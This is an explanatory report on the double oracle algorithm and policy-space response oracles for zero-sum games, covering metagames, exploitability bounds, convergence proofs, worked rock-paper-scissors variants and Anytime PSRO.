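# The double oracle method and policy-space response oracles: metagame equilibria, convergence and exponential lower bounds

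## What kind of game is being solved, and why not solve it directly?

The double oracle method computes optimal play in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), for games with far too many strategies to list. The method solves a series of small games in place of the large one. A later generalisation, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), fills the small games with strategies that a computer learns through training. Both methods use a modest amount of game theory, most of which can be illustrated with rock-paper-scissors.

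### Matrix games

The simplest zero-sum game is a table of numbers. One player picks a row, the other picks a column at the same moment, and the column player pays the row player the number where the two meet. A negative number means that the row player pays. For rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 1 the table is:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
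| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The rows and columns are the players' pure strategies. Here a pure strategy is a single gesture. In general it is a complete plan that fixes an action for every situation a player can distinguish, and machine learning researchers call it a policy. A mixture, or mixed strategy, is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and its support is the set of pure strategies it plays with positive probability. A player who chooses rock or paper with equal probability has a support of size two. If A is the table, p the row player's mixture and q the column player's, then the row player's expected payoff is pᵀAq, the sum of the table's entries, each weighted by the probability that its row and column are played together.

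A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given opponent mixture. Suppose the column player chooses rock with probability 1/2 and paper and scissors with probability 1/4 each. Against this, rock earns 0 on average, paper earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and scissors earns −1/4, so paper is the best response. A mixture earns a weighted average of what its pure strategies earn, so it cannot earn more than the best of them. Some pure strategy is therefore always a best response. There may be several best responses. For example, every pure or mixed strategy earns 0 on average against an opponent who plays all three gestures equally often.

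### The value of a game

Now let one player announce a strategy before the other chooses. If the announcement must be a pure strategy, whoever goes first at rock-paper-scissors loses 1. If it may be a mixture, the first player can announce equal thirds and lose nothing on average, whatever the reply. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that going first costs nothing in any finite two-player zero-sum game, provided that the players may mix. This is the minimax theorem:

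max over p of (min over q of pᵀAq) = min over q of (max over p of pᵀAq) = v

The left expression is the most the row player can guarantee when announcing first. The middle expression is the least the column player can hold the row player to when the column player announces first. Both equal v, the value of the game, which is 0 for rock-paper-scissors.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixtures that are best responses to each other. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, derive from the minimax theorem that in two-player zero-sum games these are exactly the pairs in which each player's mixture secures the best possible guarantee. It follows that every equilibrium has the same payoff, v, and that a player can play their part of any equilibrium, whichever one the opponent chooses. Neither is guaranteed in other games. In the textbook's example, a husband and wife want to see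 a film together but prefer different films. Going together to either film is an equilibrium, but if each plays their part of a different equilibrium, they go to separate films and get a payoff of zero. Zero-sum games have no such coordination problem, so "solving the game" can mean finding one equilibrium.

An equilibrium mixture protects its player but is not designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time earns 0 on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round. However, a best response to one opponent can be highly exploitable if the model of that opponent is wrong, as *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on modelling opponents in poker, points out. For example, always playing paper loses every round if the opponent plays scissors instead.

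Algorithms often stop near an equilibrium without reaching one. A pair of mixtures is an ε-Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategy. In this report, exploitability is the larger of the two players' gains from switching to a best response. Suppose the row player uses the mixture (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and the column player uses equal thirds. The expected payoff is 0. The row player cannot gain by switching, but the column player can gain 1/4 by switching to paper, so the exploitability is 1/4. Measuring exploitability requires a best response for each player, but not knowledge of the equilibrium.

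Definitions vary between papers. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) uses the largest gain, as here. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the average over the players, which is 1/8 in the example. *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) also uses the average, and notes that an average of ε guarantees only a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. This is because one player can account for the entire gain, as in the example. OpenSpiel, a widely used software library of games, reports the sum of the gains under the name NashConv. Two papers can therefore report values that differ by a factor of two for the same strategies.

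### Solving a game that fits on the page

When the whole matrix is available, the problem reduces to a linear program, meaning the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, gives the standard derivation. The column player wants the mixture q with the smallest worst-case loss. Since some pure strategy is always a best response, the worst case is just the largest of the payoffs that the individual rows earn against q. So the column player should

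minimise v, subject to (Aq)ᵢ ≤ v for every row i, with all qⱼ ≥ 0 and the qⱼ adding up to 1.

For rock-paper-scissors the three row constraints are

- rock: q(scissors) − q(paper) ≤ v
- paper: q(rock) − q(scissors) ≤ v
- scissors: q(paper) − q(rock) ≤ v

Adding the three constraints cancels the left sides and leaves 0 ≤ 3v, so v cannot be negative. When v = 0, the constraints require that scissors be no more likely than paper, paper no more likely than rock, and rock no more likely than scissors. The three probabilities must therefore be equal, so each is 1/3.

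The row player's problem is the dual of this program, a companion program that every linear program has. The two have the same optimal value by the duality theorem of linear programming, and the minimax theorem follows. Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2014) note in *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* that the computation takes time polynomial in the size of the matrix, so a game is easy to solve if its matrix can be written down at a manageable size.

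### Games whose matrix does not fit

Most games of interest are not given as a matrix. Poker, for example, is given as a set of rules about who moves when and who sees what. The usual formal model for such a game is the extensive-form game, which *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) describes as a tree. Each inner node belongs to one of the players or to chance, the branches are the available actions, and each leaf carries payoffs. Information sets group the nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart, and the player must behave the same way at every node in a set. A pure strategy picks one action for each of the player's information sets.

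Rock-paper-scissors fits this form if one player moves first and the other then moves without seeing that move. The second player has three nodes, one after each gesture, but they form a single information set, so the second player still has three pure strategies. If the second player could see the first move, each node would be its own information set. A pure strategy would then specify a reply to each gesture, so the second player would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 pure strategies.

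The choices multiply in this way at every information set. A player with 10 information sets and 3 actions at each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pure strategies, and if the opponent has as many, the matrix has about 3.5 billion entries. With 20 information sets, each player has about 3.5 billion pure strategies. Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with a six-card deck, has 936 information sets according to *StratFormer*. At least one of the two players has 468 or more of these, and even with only two actions at each, that player has at least 2⁴⁶⁸ pure strategies, a 141-digit number. Some of these strategies are duplicates, because they differ only at information sets that the player's own earlier moves rule out. The software for solving small games described in *Game Theory Explorer* (2014) merges such duplicates, but the number left is in general still exponential in the size of the tree.

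Despite this, Leduc hold'em is easy for a computer to solve, and researchers use it as a test case because they can calculate its equilibrium. If the players have perfect recall, meaning that they never forget what they knew or did, a different linear program called the sequence form avoids pure strategies altogether. It has one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions, which gives the probability with which the player carries out that sequence. At each information set, the probabilities of the sequences that continue from it must add up to the probability of the sequence that led there. The number of sequences grows only linearly with the size of the game tree. The player with 10 information sets and 3 actions at each has 31 sequences, counting the empty one, compared with 59,049 pure strategies.

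The size of the game tree limits the sequence form. Bošanský and colleagues observe that the tree grows exponentially with the number of moves in the game. It gives every history its own node, even when two histories leave the players in the same position. Partially observable stochastic games don't require a separate node for each history. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) defines a version in which the game moves between a finite number of states. In each state both players act at once, their actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and each player receives an observation that may reveal the state fully, partly or not at all. The players receive their payoffs at the end. Different histories may lead to the same state, so a long game can have a short description.

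Their simplest example is a guessing game. One player picks a string of k bits, the other guesses each bit as it is picked, and the guesser wins only if the whole string matches. One state per round can describe the game, because the first mismatch decides the result. But a policy must choose a bit for every round, so each player has 2ᵏ policies. At k = 30, this description has 30 states and two possible endings, while each player has over a billion policies and a tree of the same game has more than 500 million nodes in the last round alone.

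Observations make the number of policies grow even faster, because a policy can react differently to each sequence of observations. A player who sees one of two signals before each of 10 decisions can face 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 different sequences. With two actions available after each sequence, there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, a number with 616 digits. Zhang and Sandholm accordingly describe converting such a game to a matrix as doubly exponential in general.

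Two kinds of game are exceptions. If both players always see the true state, as in the guessing game, we can solve the game in polynomial time by working backwards from the end and solving one small matrix game per state. If the states form a tree, we can use the sequence form. Neither method works for partially observable games in general.

### One player at a time

The double oracle method builds on the fact that a game becomes much simpler when one player's mixed strategy is fixed. That player's choices are then random events with known probabilities, so finding a best response is an optimisation problem for the other player alone.

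McMahan and colleagues had in mind the example of a robot playing laser tag. It must cross a room on a known map to reach a goal, while an adversary places a sensor in one of 4 locations, facing one of 8 directions. The robot cannot detect the sensor and wants to spend as little time as possible in view. Its pure strategies are plans for crossing the room, and there are far too many to list. But if each of the 32 placements has a fixed probability, we can calculate the probability that the sensor covers any given spot on the map. A route's expected time in view is the sum of these probabilities along it. The best response is therefore a shortest path, with the probabilities as lengths, and a standard search algorithm such as A\* can find it without going through all the routes. If the robot's movements are themselves uncertain, value iteration can find the best response instead. It repeatedly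 updates the expected time in view on the way to the goal from each position, using the estimates for the positions that may come next.

In this literature, an oracle is any procedure that returns an exact or approximate best response. Bošanský and colleagues attribute the name to the speed of these procedures, which can also use knowledge specific to the game. When an exact procedure is impractical, reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, can provide an approximate one. Bošanský and colleagues add that oracles are useful because, in many games, an equilibrium often needs only a small fraction of the strategies. In the laser-tag solution, four of the adversary's 32 placements carry 99% of the probability.

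A best response is not always easy to compute, however. The robot's problem is easy because the robot knows its own position, and the hidden sensor affects only penalties that the robot never observes. It can therefore average over the possible sensor placements without losing anything. If the robot could tell when it was being watched, it could learn about the sensor's location as it moved, and a good plan might include a detour to learn more. McMahan and colleagues exclude this case because it turns the task into a partially observable decision problem. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed that an optimal policy can be found in polynomial time when the decision-maker sees the state, but that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the state is only partly visible. This makes it at least as hard as every problem solvable with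 a polynomial amount of memory, and very probably beyond any polynomial-time algorithm. For a general partially observable game, even a single call to an exact oracle may therefore be intractable.

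## How does the double oracle method build its metagame?

The double oracle method extends a simpler one that needs an oracle for only one player. In the laser-tag problem, the robot has too many routes to list, but the adversary has only 32 sensor placements. McMahan and colleagues therefore began with a single-oracle algorithm, which builds up a list of routes. It starts from any mixture of placements, for example all 32 with equal probability, and finds the robot's best route against it. It then solves the small matrix game between the routes found so far and all 32 placements. The solution includes a new mixture of placements, and the algorithm finds the best route against that mixture. It repeats these steps until the best route is already on the list.

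Listing every sensor placement can take too much memory. The program stores each placement as a cost vector, which gives the cost of every move from every cell of the map. A step to a neighbouring cell costs 1, and being seen adds between 10 and 20, depending on how close the sensor is. On the finest map, with 269 × 226 cells and 16 possible moves from each, a cost vector has nearly a million entries, and 32 of them take up about 236 megabytes. If the adversary places two sensors among 100 possible sites, there are 4,950 pairs of sites. If a spot in view of both sensors costs the robot no more than a spot in view of one, the cost of a pair is not the sum of two separate costs, so every pair needs its own vector. On the finest map these vectors would fill about 36 gigabytes, while the test computer had 512 megabytes of memory.

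McMahan and colleagues' solution was to give the adversary a growing list and an oracle as well.

### The algorithm

The double oracle algorithm applies to any two-player zero-sum matrix game. As before, A is the table of payoffs to the row player and v is the value of the full game. X and Y are the two populations, and ε is the error the user will accept.

1. Put one pure strategy for the row player in X and one for the column player in Y.
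2. Solve the metagame, in which the row player may use only X and the column player only Y. This gives a meta-Nash equilibrium (p, q).
3. Call the row player's oracle to find a best response x to q among all the strategies of the full game. Let u be the payoff of x against q. No strategy earns more than u against q, so v ≤ u.
4. Call the column player's oracle to find a best response y to p, again in the full game. Let ℓ be the payoff that p earns against y. The mixture p never earns less than ℓ, so v ≥ ℓ.
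5. If u − ℓ ≤ ε, stop and return (p, q). Otherwise add x to X and y to Y, and go back to step 2.

The gap u − ℓ is the sum of what the two players could each gain by switching to a best response, so it is at least the exploitability of (p, q) and at most twice that. In McMahan and colleagues' paper, the row player minimizes the payoff, so the row player's oracle gives the lower bound and the column player's oracle gives the upper bound.

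The program never needs the whole table A, because it can calculate the payoff for a pair of strategies when the pair first appears, for instance by adding up the costs along a route. When both populations grow from k strategies to k + 1, it has 2k + 1 new payoffs to calculate. At iteration 100 the metagame has at most 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, however large the full table is. The strategies can still take up a lot of space. *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (McMahan, 2006) applied the method to Rhode Island hold'em, a simplified poker game in which a single strategy needs about 7 megabytes.

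The oracles depend on the problem. In the 2003 experiments, the adversary's oracle calculated the expected cost of every placement and chose the placement with the highest. Even with this crude oracle, the double oracle algorithm was faster than the single-oracle one on all seven test problems. Other games need a more sophisticated oracle for the second player. *Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) studies a game in which one player, Blue, picks a route through a road network while the other, Red, picks a set of roads to block. Each road has a price, and Red has a fixed budget. Blue's oracle is again a shortest-path search. The value to Red of blocking a road is the penalty for driving on it when blocked, multiplied by the probability that Blue's route uses it. Red's oracle must find the most valuable set of roads that the budget can buy. This is the knapsack problem,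 which is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. However, specialised programs often solve it quickly in practice, and dynamic programming gives an exact answer if the prices or the penalties are whole numbers of moderate size.

### A worked example

Take rock-paper-scissors, but let paper beat rock by 2 instead of 1, and add a fourth action D that loses 1 to each of the others. The full game is:

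| | R | P | S | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| **P** | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **S** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **D** | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

**Iteration 1.** Both players start with R, so the metagame has one entry:

| | R |
|---|---|
| **R** | 0 |

The metagame's only equilibrium is (R, R), with payoff 0. In the full game, the row player's actions earn 0, 2, −1 and −1 against R. The best response is P, which earns 2, so v ≤ 2. The game is symmetric, so the column player's best response is also P, and v ≥ −2. Both players add P to the metagame.

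**Iteration 2.** The metagame is now:

| | R | P |
|---|---|---|
| **R** | 0 | −2 |
| **P** | 2 | 0 |

P is better than R whatever the opponent does, so the equilibrium is (P, P), again with payoff 0. Against P, the four actions earn −2, 0, 1 and −1, so the best response is S, with a gain of 1. The bounds tighten to −1 ≤ v ≤ 1, and both players add S.

**Iteration 3.** The metagame contains everything except D:

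| | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| **P** | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| **S** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the opponent plays R, P and S with probabilities r, p and s. Then R earns s − 2p, P earns 2r − s and S earns p − r. In equilibrium all three earn 0, so r = p and s = 2p, giving the mixture (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). Both players choose scissors more often because scissors beats paper, which carries the extra reward. Against this mixture D earns −1, so neither player can gain by switching. Both bounds are 0, and the algorithm stops.

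D never enters the metagame. McMahan and colleagues expected the same for many strategies in their own problem, such as routes that take the robot far out of its way. The algorithm leaves these out without a programmer having to identify them and remove them by hand in advance.

R drops to probability 0 in iteration 2 and returns with probability 1/4 in iteration 3, which is why the algorithm keeps strategies that are not currently in use. If each player kept only the latest best response, both would cycle endlessly from R to P to S.

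The example also shows why the stopping rule should use the bounds. According to *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), double oracle programs more commonly stop when the equilibrium payoff of the metagame changes by less than some threshold between iterations. In the four-action game this payoff is 0 in every iteration, so a program with that rule would stop at iteration 2 and return (P, P), which loses 1 to scissors. McMahan and colleagues also give another rule, which is to stop when both oracles return strategies that are already in the populations. That rule is safe but can add an unnecessary iteration. If D had earned 0 against the final mixture, an oracle might have returned D, and the program would have continued even though it had already found an equilibrium.

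### Missing constraints and missing variables

The same process has a long history in linear programming. The column player's linear program for the full game has a variable for each column and a constraint for each row. The metagame's program is the same, except that most of the variables and constraints are missing. In iteration 2 of the example, the column player should

minimise v, subject to −2q(P) ≤ v for row R and 2q(R) ≤ v for row P, with q(R) and q(P) non-negative and adding up to 1.

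The solution is q(P) = 1 and v = 0. The missing constraint for row S is q(P) − q(R) ≤ v. Putting in the solution gives 1 ≤ 0, a violation of 1, which equals the gain from switching to S. The missing constraint for row D gives −1 ≤ 0, which holds. Finding the row player's best response therefore means finding the constraint that the current solution violates most. Adding that constraint and solving again is called constraint generation.

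A column S outside the metagame is a missing variable, which has the same effect as fixing q(S) at 0. The column player's oracle looks for the variable that would help most, and adding it is called column generation. Horčík, Torralba and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games*, and Bošanský and colleagues relate the double oracle algorithm to these two techniques.

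The single-oracle algorithm generates only constraints. It applies Benders' decomposition, a 1962 technique that splits a large linear program into a small "master" program and a separate subproblem. McMahan explains in his thesis that the master program is the matrix game with the routes found so far, and the subproblem is the search for a best route. A path-finding algorithm solves this subproblem much faster than a general linear programming package. Each new route rules out, or "cuts off", some mixtures of placements that had looked better for the adversary than they were, so McMahan also classes the technique as a cutting-plane method.

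Because the double oracle method generates both constraints and variables, its metagame's value can be above or below v. A missing constraint can only lower the value, because it makes the column player's task look too easy, and a missing variable can only raise it, because it takes away one of the column player's options. With a single oracle for the row player, only constraints are missing, so the metagame's value rises towards v from below. Suppose instead that both players have oracles in the four-action game, and that the row player starts with R and the column player with P. The algorithm then takes five iterations, and the metagame's values are −2, 1, −1/2, 1/2 and 0. The metagame's value alone therefore does not bound v, and the algorithm needs the bounds from its two oracles. These bounds can temporarily loosen, as in this run, where the upper bound is 1 in the first two iterations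 and 3/2 in the third. Bošanský and colleagues therefore keep the tightest bounds found so far.

### What the algorithm leaves open

The five steps can produce different runs on the same game. Zhang and Sandholm name three choices that the algorithm leaves unspecified: the starting strategies, which meta-Nash equilibrium to use when there are several, and which best response to add when there are several. The players may also add strategies at the same time or in turn. Any of these choices can change the number of iterations.

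McMahan and colleagues allow any starting row and column. In the four-action game, the algorithm needs three iterations if both players start with R, but five if the column player starts with P instead. If both start with D, it needs at least four, and the metagame grows into the full game, because both players still have to find the other three actions. In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, the attacking player starts with a random policy. Someone who knows the game can choose a better starting point, and McMahan's thesis suggests a collection of expert-written strategies.

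The choice between tied best responses can also affect how the algorithm converges. When both players start with D, the actions R, P and S are equally good responses. If both oracles return the same one, the algorithm finishes in four iterations. If the row player's oracle returns R and the column player's returns P, it takes six, even if the players add only strategies that improve their payoff. Horčík and colleagues saw a similar effect in a planning problem where an adversary controls the costs of actions. They solved the same task using three versions of the planner that served as one player's oracle. All three always found an optimal plan, but not always the same one, and the gap between the bounds shrank differently with each version.

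The choice of meta-Nash equilibrium can delay the end of the run even when the metagame already contains the strategies needed for a Nash equilibrium of the full game. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) summarises the method as repeating until the populations contain the support of a Nash equilibrium. The algorithm cannot finish before then, but it may not finish immediately. Suppose that two of the row player's strategies do equally well in the metagame and either could be part of a meta-Nash equilibrium. One is optimal in the full game, while the other loses to a strategy that the column player has not yet found. The run can end if the solver picks the optimal one, but if it picks the other, the column player adds the new strategy and the algorithm takes at least one more iteration. Some later methods respond to a mixture that is not a meta-Nash equilibrium,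 and Zhang and colleagues show that this can greatly change how many strategies a method must add.

The original algorithm adds a strategy for each player in the same iteration. The version in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) alternates between players. One player adds a best response, the program solves the metagame again, and then the other player responds to the new solution. Each response therefore takes the opponent's latest addition into account, but alternating does not always reduce the number of oracle calls. In the four-action game, with both players starting from R and the row player going first, it takes seven calls, compared with six for the original algorithm.

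Bošanský and colleagues compared these two schedules with a third, in which the program computes a response only for the player whose bound is further from the metagame's value. They used their own variant of the algorithm, which adds sequences of actions instead of complete strategies. In one border-patrol game, responding for both players took 187 iterations, or 374 best responses, and 82 seconds. Alternating took 344 best responses and 54 seconds, and the third schedule took 209 best responses and 21 seconds. The differences were usually much smaller. On average across their border-patrol games, alternating cut the running time by 7% and the third schedule cut it by 12%. In their poker games, the reductions were 13% and 18%.

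## Why can nothing beat the final mixture, and what holds before the end?

McMahan and colleagues proved that in a finite zero-sum game, the double oracle algorithm always ends at a Nash equilibrium of the full game, as long as both oracles return true best responses. The starting strategies, the schedule and how ties are broken can change how long the algorithm runs and which equilibrium it returns, but not whether it returns one. The short proof also gives a certificate that a user can check at any iteration.

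### Why the bounds certify an equilibrium

Let (p, q) be the meta-Nash equilibrium at some iteration and let m = pᵀAq be its payoff, the value of the metagame. As before, u is what the row player's best response earns against q, ℓ is what p earns against the column player's best response, and v is the value of the full game.

1. The bounds enclose v. The mixture p guarantees the row player at least ℓ, and q holds the row player to at most u, so ℓ ≤ v ≤ u.
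2. The bounds also enclose m. The best strategy in X earns exactly m against q, because (p, q) is an equilibrium of the metagame. The row player's oracle searches X and everything outside it, so it finds a strategy that earns at least m. Therefore u ≥ m, and likewise ℓ ≤ m.
3. The row player can gain u − m by switching strategy, and the column player can gain m − ℓ. If neither oracle finds a strategy that improves on m, both gains are 0 and u = m = ℓ. Since v lies between ℓ and u, it equals m as well. Neither player can gain by switching to any strategy of the full game, so (p, q) is a Nash equilibrium of the full game.

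These steps also apply to a run that stops early. The two gains add up to the gap u − ℓ, so if the gap is at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε. The pair is then an ε-Nash equilibrium, and m is within ε of v. Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, prefer this stopping rule for that reason. The rule that waits until both oracles return strategies the players already have does not measure how good an unfinished answer is.

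Step 1 does not require p and q to come from the same metagame, or from any metagame. A program can therefore pair the row mixture that has the highest ℓ so far with the column mixture that has the lowest u so far, even if they come from different iterations. The gap between those two bounds is the sum of the players' gains for that pair.

The certificate does not depend on where the populations came from either. *CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to solve a series of related games in which a defender inspects three targets and an attacker attacks three. The values and costs of the targets change from game to game. A model trained on earlier solutions supplies the starting strategies for the next game. Poor ones can waste time, but they cannot produce a false certificate, because the oracles still search every strategy each player has, up to 9,880 in the largest games.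 The paper also proves that changing every payoff by at most δ changes the gap of a given pair by at most 2δ. If the payoffs used are wrong by up to 0.01 and the computed gap is 0.05, the true gap is at most 0.07.

These guarantees assume that each oracle finds a best response. If the row player's oracle misses the best response, the computed u is too low and may fall below v. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* uses a learned oracle with no known error bound, so it calls its result only an "empirical equilibrium".

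### Why the algorithm must stop

If the gap is still positive, at least one player, say the row player, can gain by switching. The best response x earns more than m against q, while every strategy in X earns at most m, so x is not already in X. Every iteration except the last therefore adds at least one new pure strategy, and because a finite game has only finitely many, the method must stop.

This gives a bound on the length of the run. If the full game has N row strategies and M column strategies, and the starting populations are X and Y, the algorithm can expand the metagame at most

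(N − |X|) + (M − |Y|)

times, the number of pure strategies not yet in the populations. One more iteration confirms that the gap has closed. In the four-action game from the previous section, with one starting strategy per player, this allows 3 + 3 = 6 expansions and so at most seven iterations. The runs described there took between three and six.

In the worst case the metagame grows into the full game. The last iteration then solves the linear program that the method was meant to avoid, after solving all the smaller ones, and McMahan and colleagues note that solving the game directly would have been faster. The bound is of little practical use for a game too large to list. In the guessing game with 30 bits, it is more than two billion expansions, and we can't tell from it whether a run will take ten iterations or a billion. Zhang and Sandholm construct games on which the number of iterations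 is exponential.

### What the final mixture guarantees

When the bounds meet, p earns at least v on average against every strategy in the full game, including those that never entered the metagame. This holds even if the opponent knows the probabilities in p, as long as they cannot predict which strategy the player will draw.

The mixture is unexploitable in the sense that no opponent can push its average payoff below v, but the player can still lose. If v is −3, the player loses 3 on average against an opponent who plays optimally, and no other strategy guarantees a better result. If v is 0 or more, no opponent can come out ahead on average. In any game that treats the two players alike, v is 0.

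The final mixture also does not earn as much as possible from a weak opponent, as rock-paper-scissors has already shown. In the four-action game, it earns 1 against an opponent who always plays D, because D loses to all three other actions, but 0 against one who always plays rock. The final mixture earns exactly v against any strategy in the support of an equilibrium. An opponent who plays such strategies in the wrong proportions therefore does no worse against it than at equilibrium, although a player who noticed the error could exploit it.

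### Exploitability can rise on the way

Before the bounds meet, the meta-Nash equilibrium may be a poor strategy, and more iterations can make it worse. Consider a game with three actions. B beats A by 1, C beats B by 10, and A and C tie:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| **C** | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Both players start with A. The best response to A is B, which gains 1, so the exploitability is 1. Both players add B. In the new metagame, B is better than A whatever the opponent does, so the meta-Nash equilibrium is (B, B). But C beats B by 10, so the exploitability rises to 10. Once both players add C, the metagame is the full game and the exploitability falls to 0.

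The second metagame misleads the players because it contains the reward for playing B but not the punishment. If C beats B by k instead of 10, the exploitability goes from 1 to k to 0, so no limit on it holds for all games. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) likewise notes that the mixture can be arbitrarily exploitable before the end.

The example enlarges one from *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022), where C beats B by only 2. The paper also includes a nine-action version in which each action beats the one before it by a growing amount, and exploitability rises in every iteration except the last.

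This doesn't matter to a user who can wait for the end. In large games, however, users usually stop when the time or computing budget runs out, and the latest mixture may then be worse than the one they started with. If the oracles are exact, a partial remedy that takes little computation is to return the mixtures with the best bounds so far. In the example, a program that stops at iteration 2 would then return A, with exploitability 1, instead of B. But some mixture of A and B is slightly better than either action alone.

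### The best mixture in a population

Suppose a player puts probability b on B and 1 − b on A. An opponent who replies with B earns 1 − b, and one who replies with C earns 10b. Raising b lowers the first payoff and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at b = 1/11, where both are 10/11. Replying with A loses 1/11. If both players use this mixture, its exploitability is therefore 10/11, compared with 10 for the meta-Nash equilibrium of the same population.

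Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture over the current populations can reach. It measures the strategies themselves, whichever mixture the solver happens to pick:

| Iteration | Population | Meta-Nash equilibrium | Exploitability of the meta-Nash equilibrium | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A, B | B | 10 | 10/11 |
| 3 | A, B, C | C, for example | 0 | 0 |

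*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "population exploitability" and used the average of the two players' gains, which gives the same numbers here. The paper shows that population exploitability never rises as the populations grow. A larger population still allows every mixture that the smaller one allowed, so the lowest exploitability cannot go up. Population exploitability reaches 0 exactly when the populations contain everything needed for an equilibrium of the full game.

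Yao and colleagues add that once population exploitability reaches 0, a meta-Nash equilibrium is an equilibrium of the full game. This is true of at least one meta-Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily of all of them. Suppose both players in the example start with A and C. The population exploitability is 0 because (C, C) is an equilibrium of the full game. But A and C tie, so every entry of the metagame is 0 and (A, A) is also a meta-Nash equilibrium. If the solver picks (A, A), B can still win 1 against A, so the algorithm has to continue.

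Population exploitability is harder to compute than the exploitability of a given pair, because it requires searching over mixtures and computing a best response to evaluate each one.

### Anytime PSRO

McAleer and colleagues base a new algorithm on the least exploitable mixture. It is called anytime double oracle because a user can stop it at any time without ending up worse off. Ordinary double oracle solves one metagame, in which both players have only their populations, while anytime double oracle solves two games that each restrict only one player. In one, the row player may use only X while the column player may use every strategy of the full game. In the other, the column player may use only Y while the row player may use every strategy. Solving each game gives the restricted player's least exploitable mixture. Each player then adds a best response to the other's mixture.

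The single-oracle algorithm for laser tag already solved one game of this type, with a restricted robot and an unrestricted adversary.

The value of the first game, L, is the highest payoff that a mixture over X can guarantee. The value of the second, U, is the lowest payoff to which a mixture over Y can hold the row player. Then L ≤ v ≤ U. Adding strategies to X never lowers L, and adding strategies to Y never raises U, so the gap U − L never grows. McAleer and colleagues define exploitability as the sum of the two players' gains, which equals this gap. Their proof covers the sum and not the larger of the two gains, although the larger gain can never exceed the sum.

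The algorithm ends when neither player has a best response outside their population. To see why the gap must then be 0, let the first game have the equilibrium (p, q′) and the second (p′, q). Every strategy in q′ is a best response to p, so all of them are in Y. Every strategy in p′ is a best response to q, so all of them are in X. Now compare payoffs:

- U = p′ᵀAq ≤ p′ᵀAq′, because q is the column player's best choice from Y against p′.
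- p′ᵀAq′ ≤ pᵀAq′ = L, because p is the row player's best choice from X against q′.

So U ≤ L. Since L ≤ v ≤ U, all three are equal and (p, q) is an equilibrium of the full game. Each earlier iteration adds a new strategy, so the number of iterations is at most the number of pure strategies in the game.

Ties require more care here than in the argument for ordinary double oracle. In the three-action game, B and C both earn 10/11 against the least exploitable mixture over A and B. If the oracles return B, which both players already have, the populations stop growing and the exploitability stays at 10/11. McAleer and colleagues therefore require the oracle to return a new best response whenever there is one. Such ties are common because the least exploitable mixture usually equalizes the opponent's payoffs from several responses. An oracle that learns by training may have trouble finding the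 new response, which McAleer and colleagues list as a weakness of the method.

The larger difficulty is that each of the two games includes all the strategies of one player. To avoid listing them, McAleer and colleagues use the opponent's oracle to find a best response to the current mixture, then a no-regret algorithm to shift probability towards the strategies in the population that do well against the responses so far. Over many rounds this approaches the least exploitable mixture. If the remaining error is at most ε, exploitability can rise by at most 2ε from one iteration to the next. In Leduc hold'em each iteration used 100 best-response computations, whereas ordinary double oracle needs one per player.

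Instead of repeating these computations, Anytime PSRO keeps training a single response. The program alternates between training the response for a few steps and adjusting the mixture, then adds the response to the population. This takes much less computation, but the guarantee no longer holds, because the partly trained response may not exploit the mixture's worst weakness.

In the experiments, the advantage was largest with exact best responses. On random games with 500 actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, anytime double oracle reached much lower exploitability than ordinary double oracle. On Leduc hold'em, the version with the no-regret algorithm was less exploitable for most of the run, but the two methods ended at about the same level. When a simple form of reinforcement learning supplied the responses, anytime PSRO was less exploitable than PSRO on Leduc, but both remained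 far more exploitable than the result of counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method for poker that works through the game tree.

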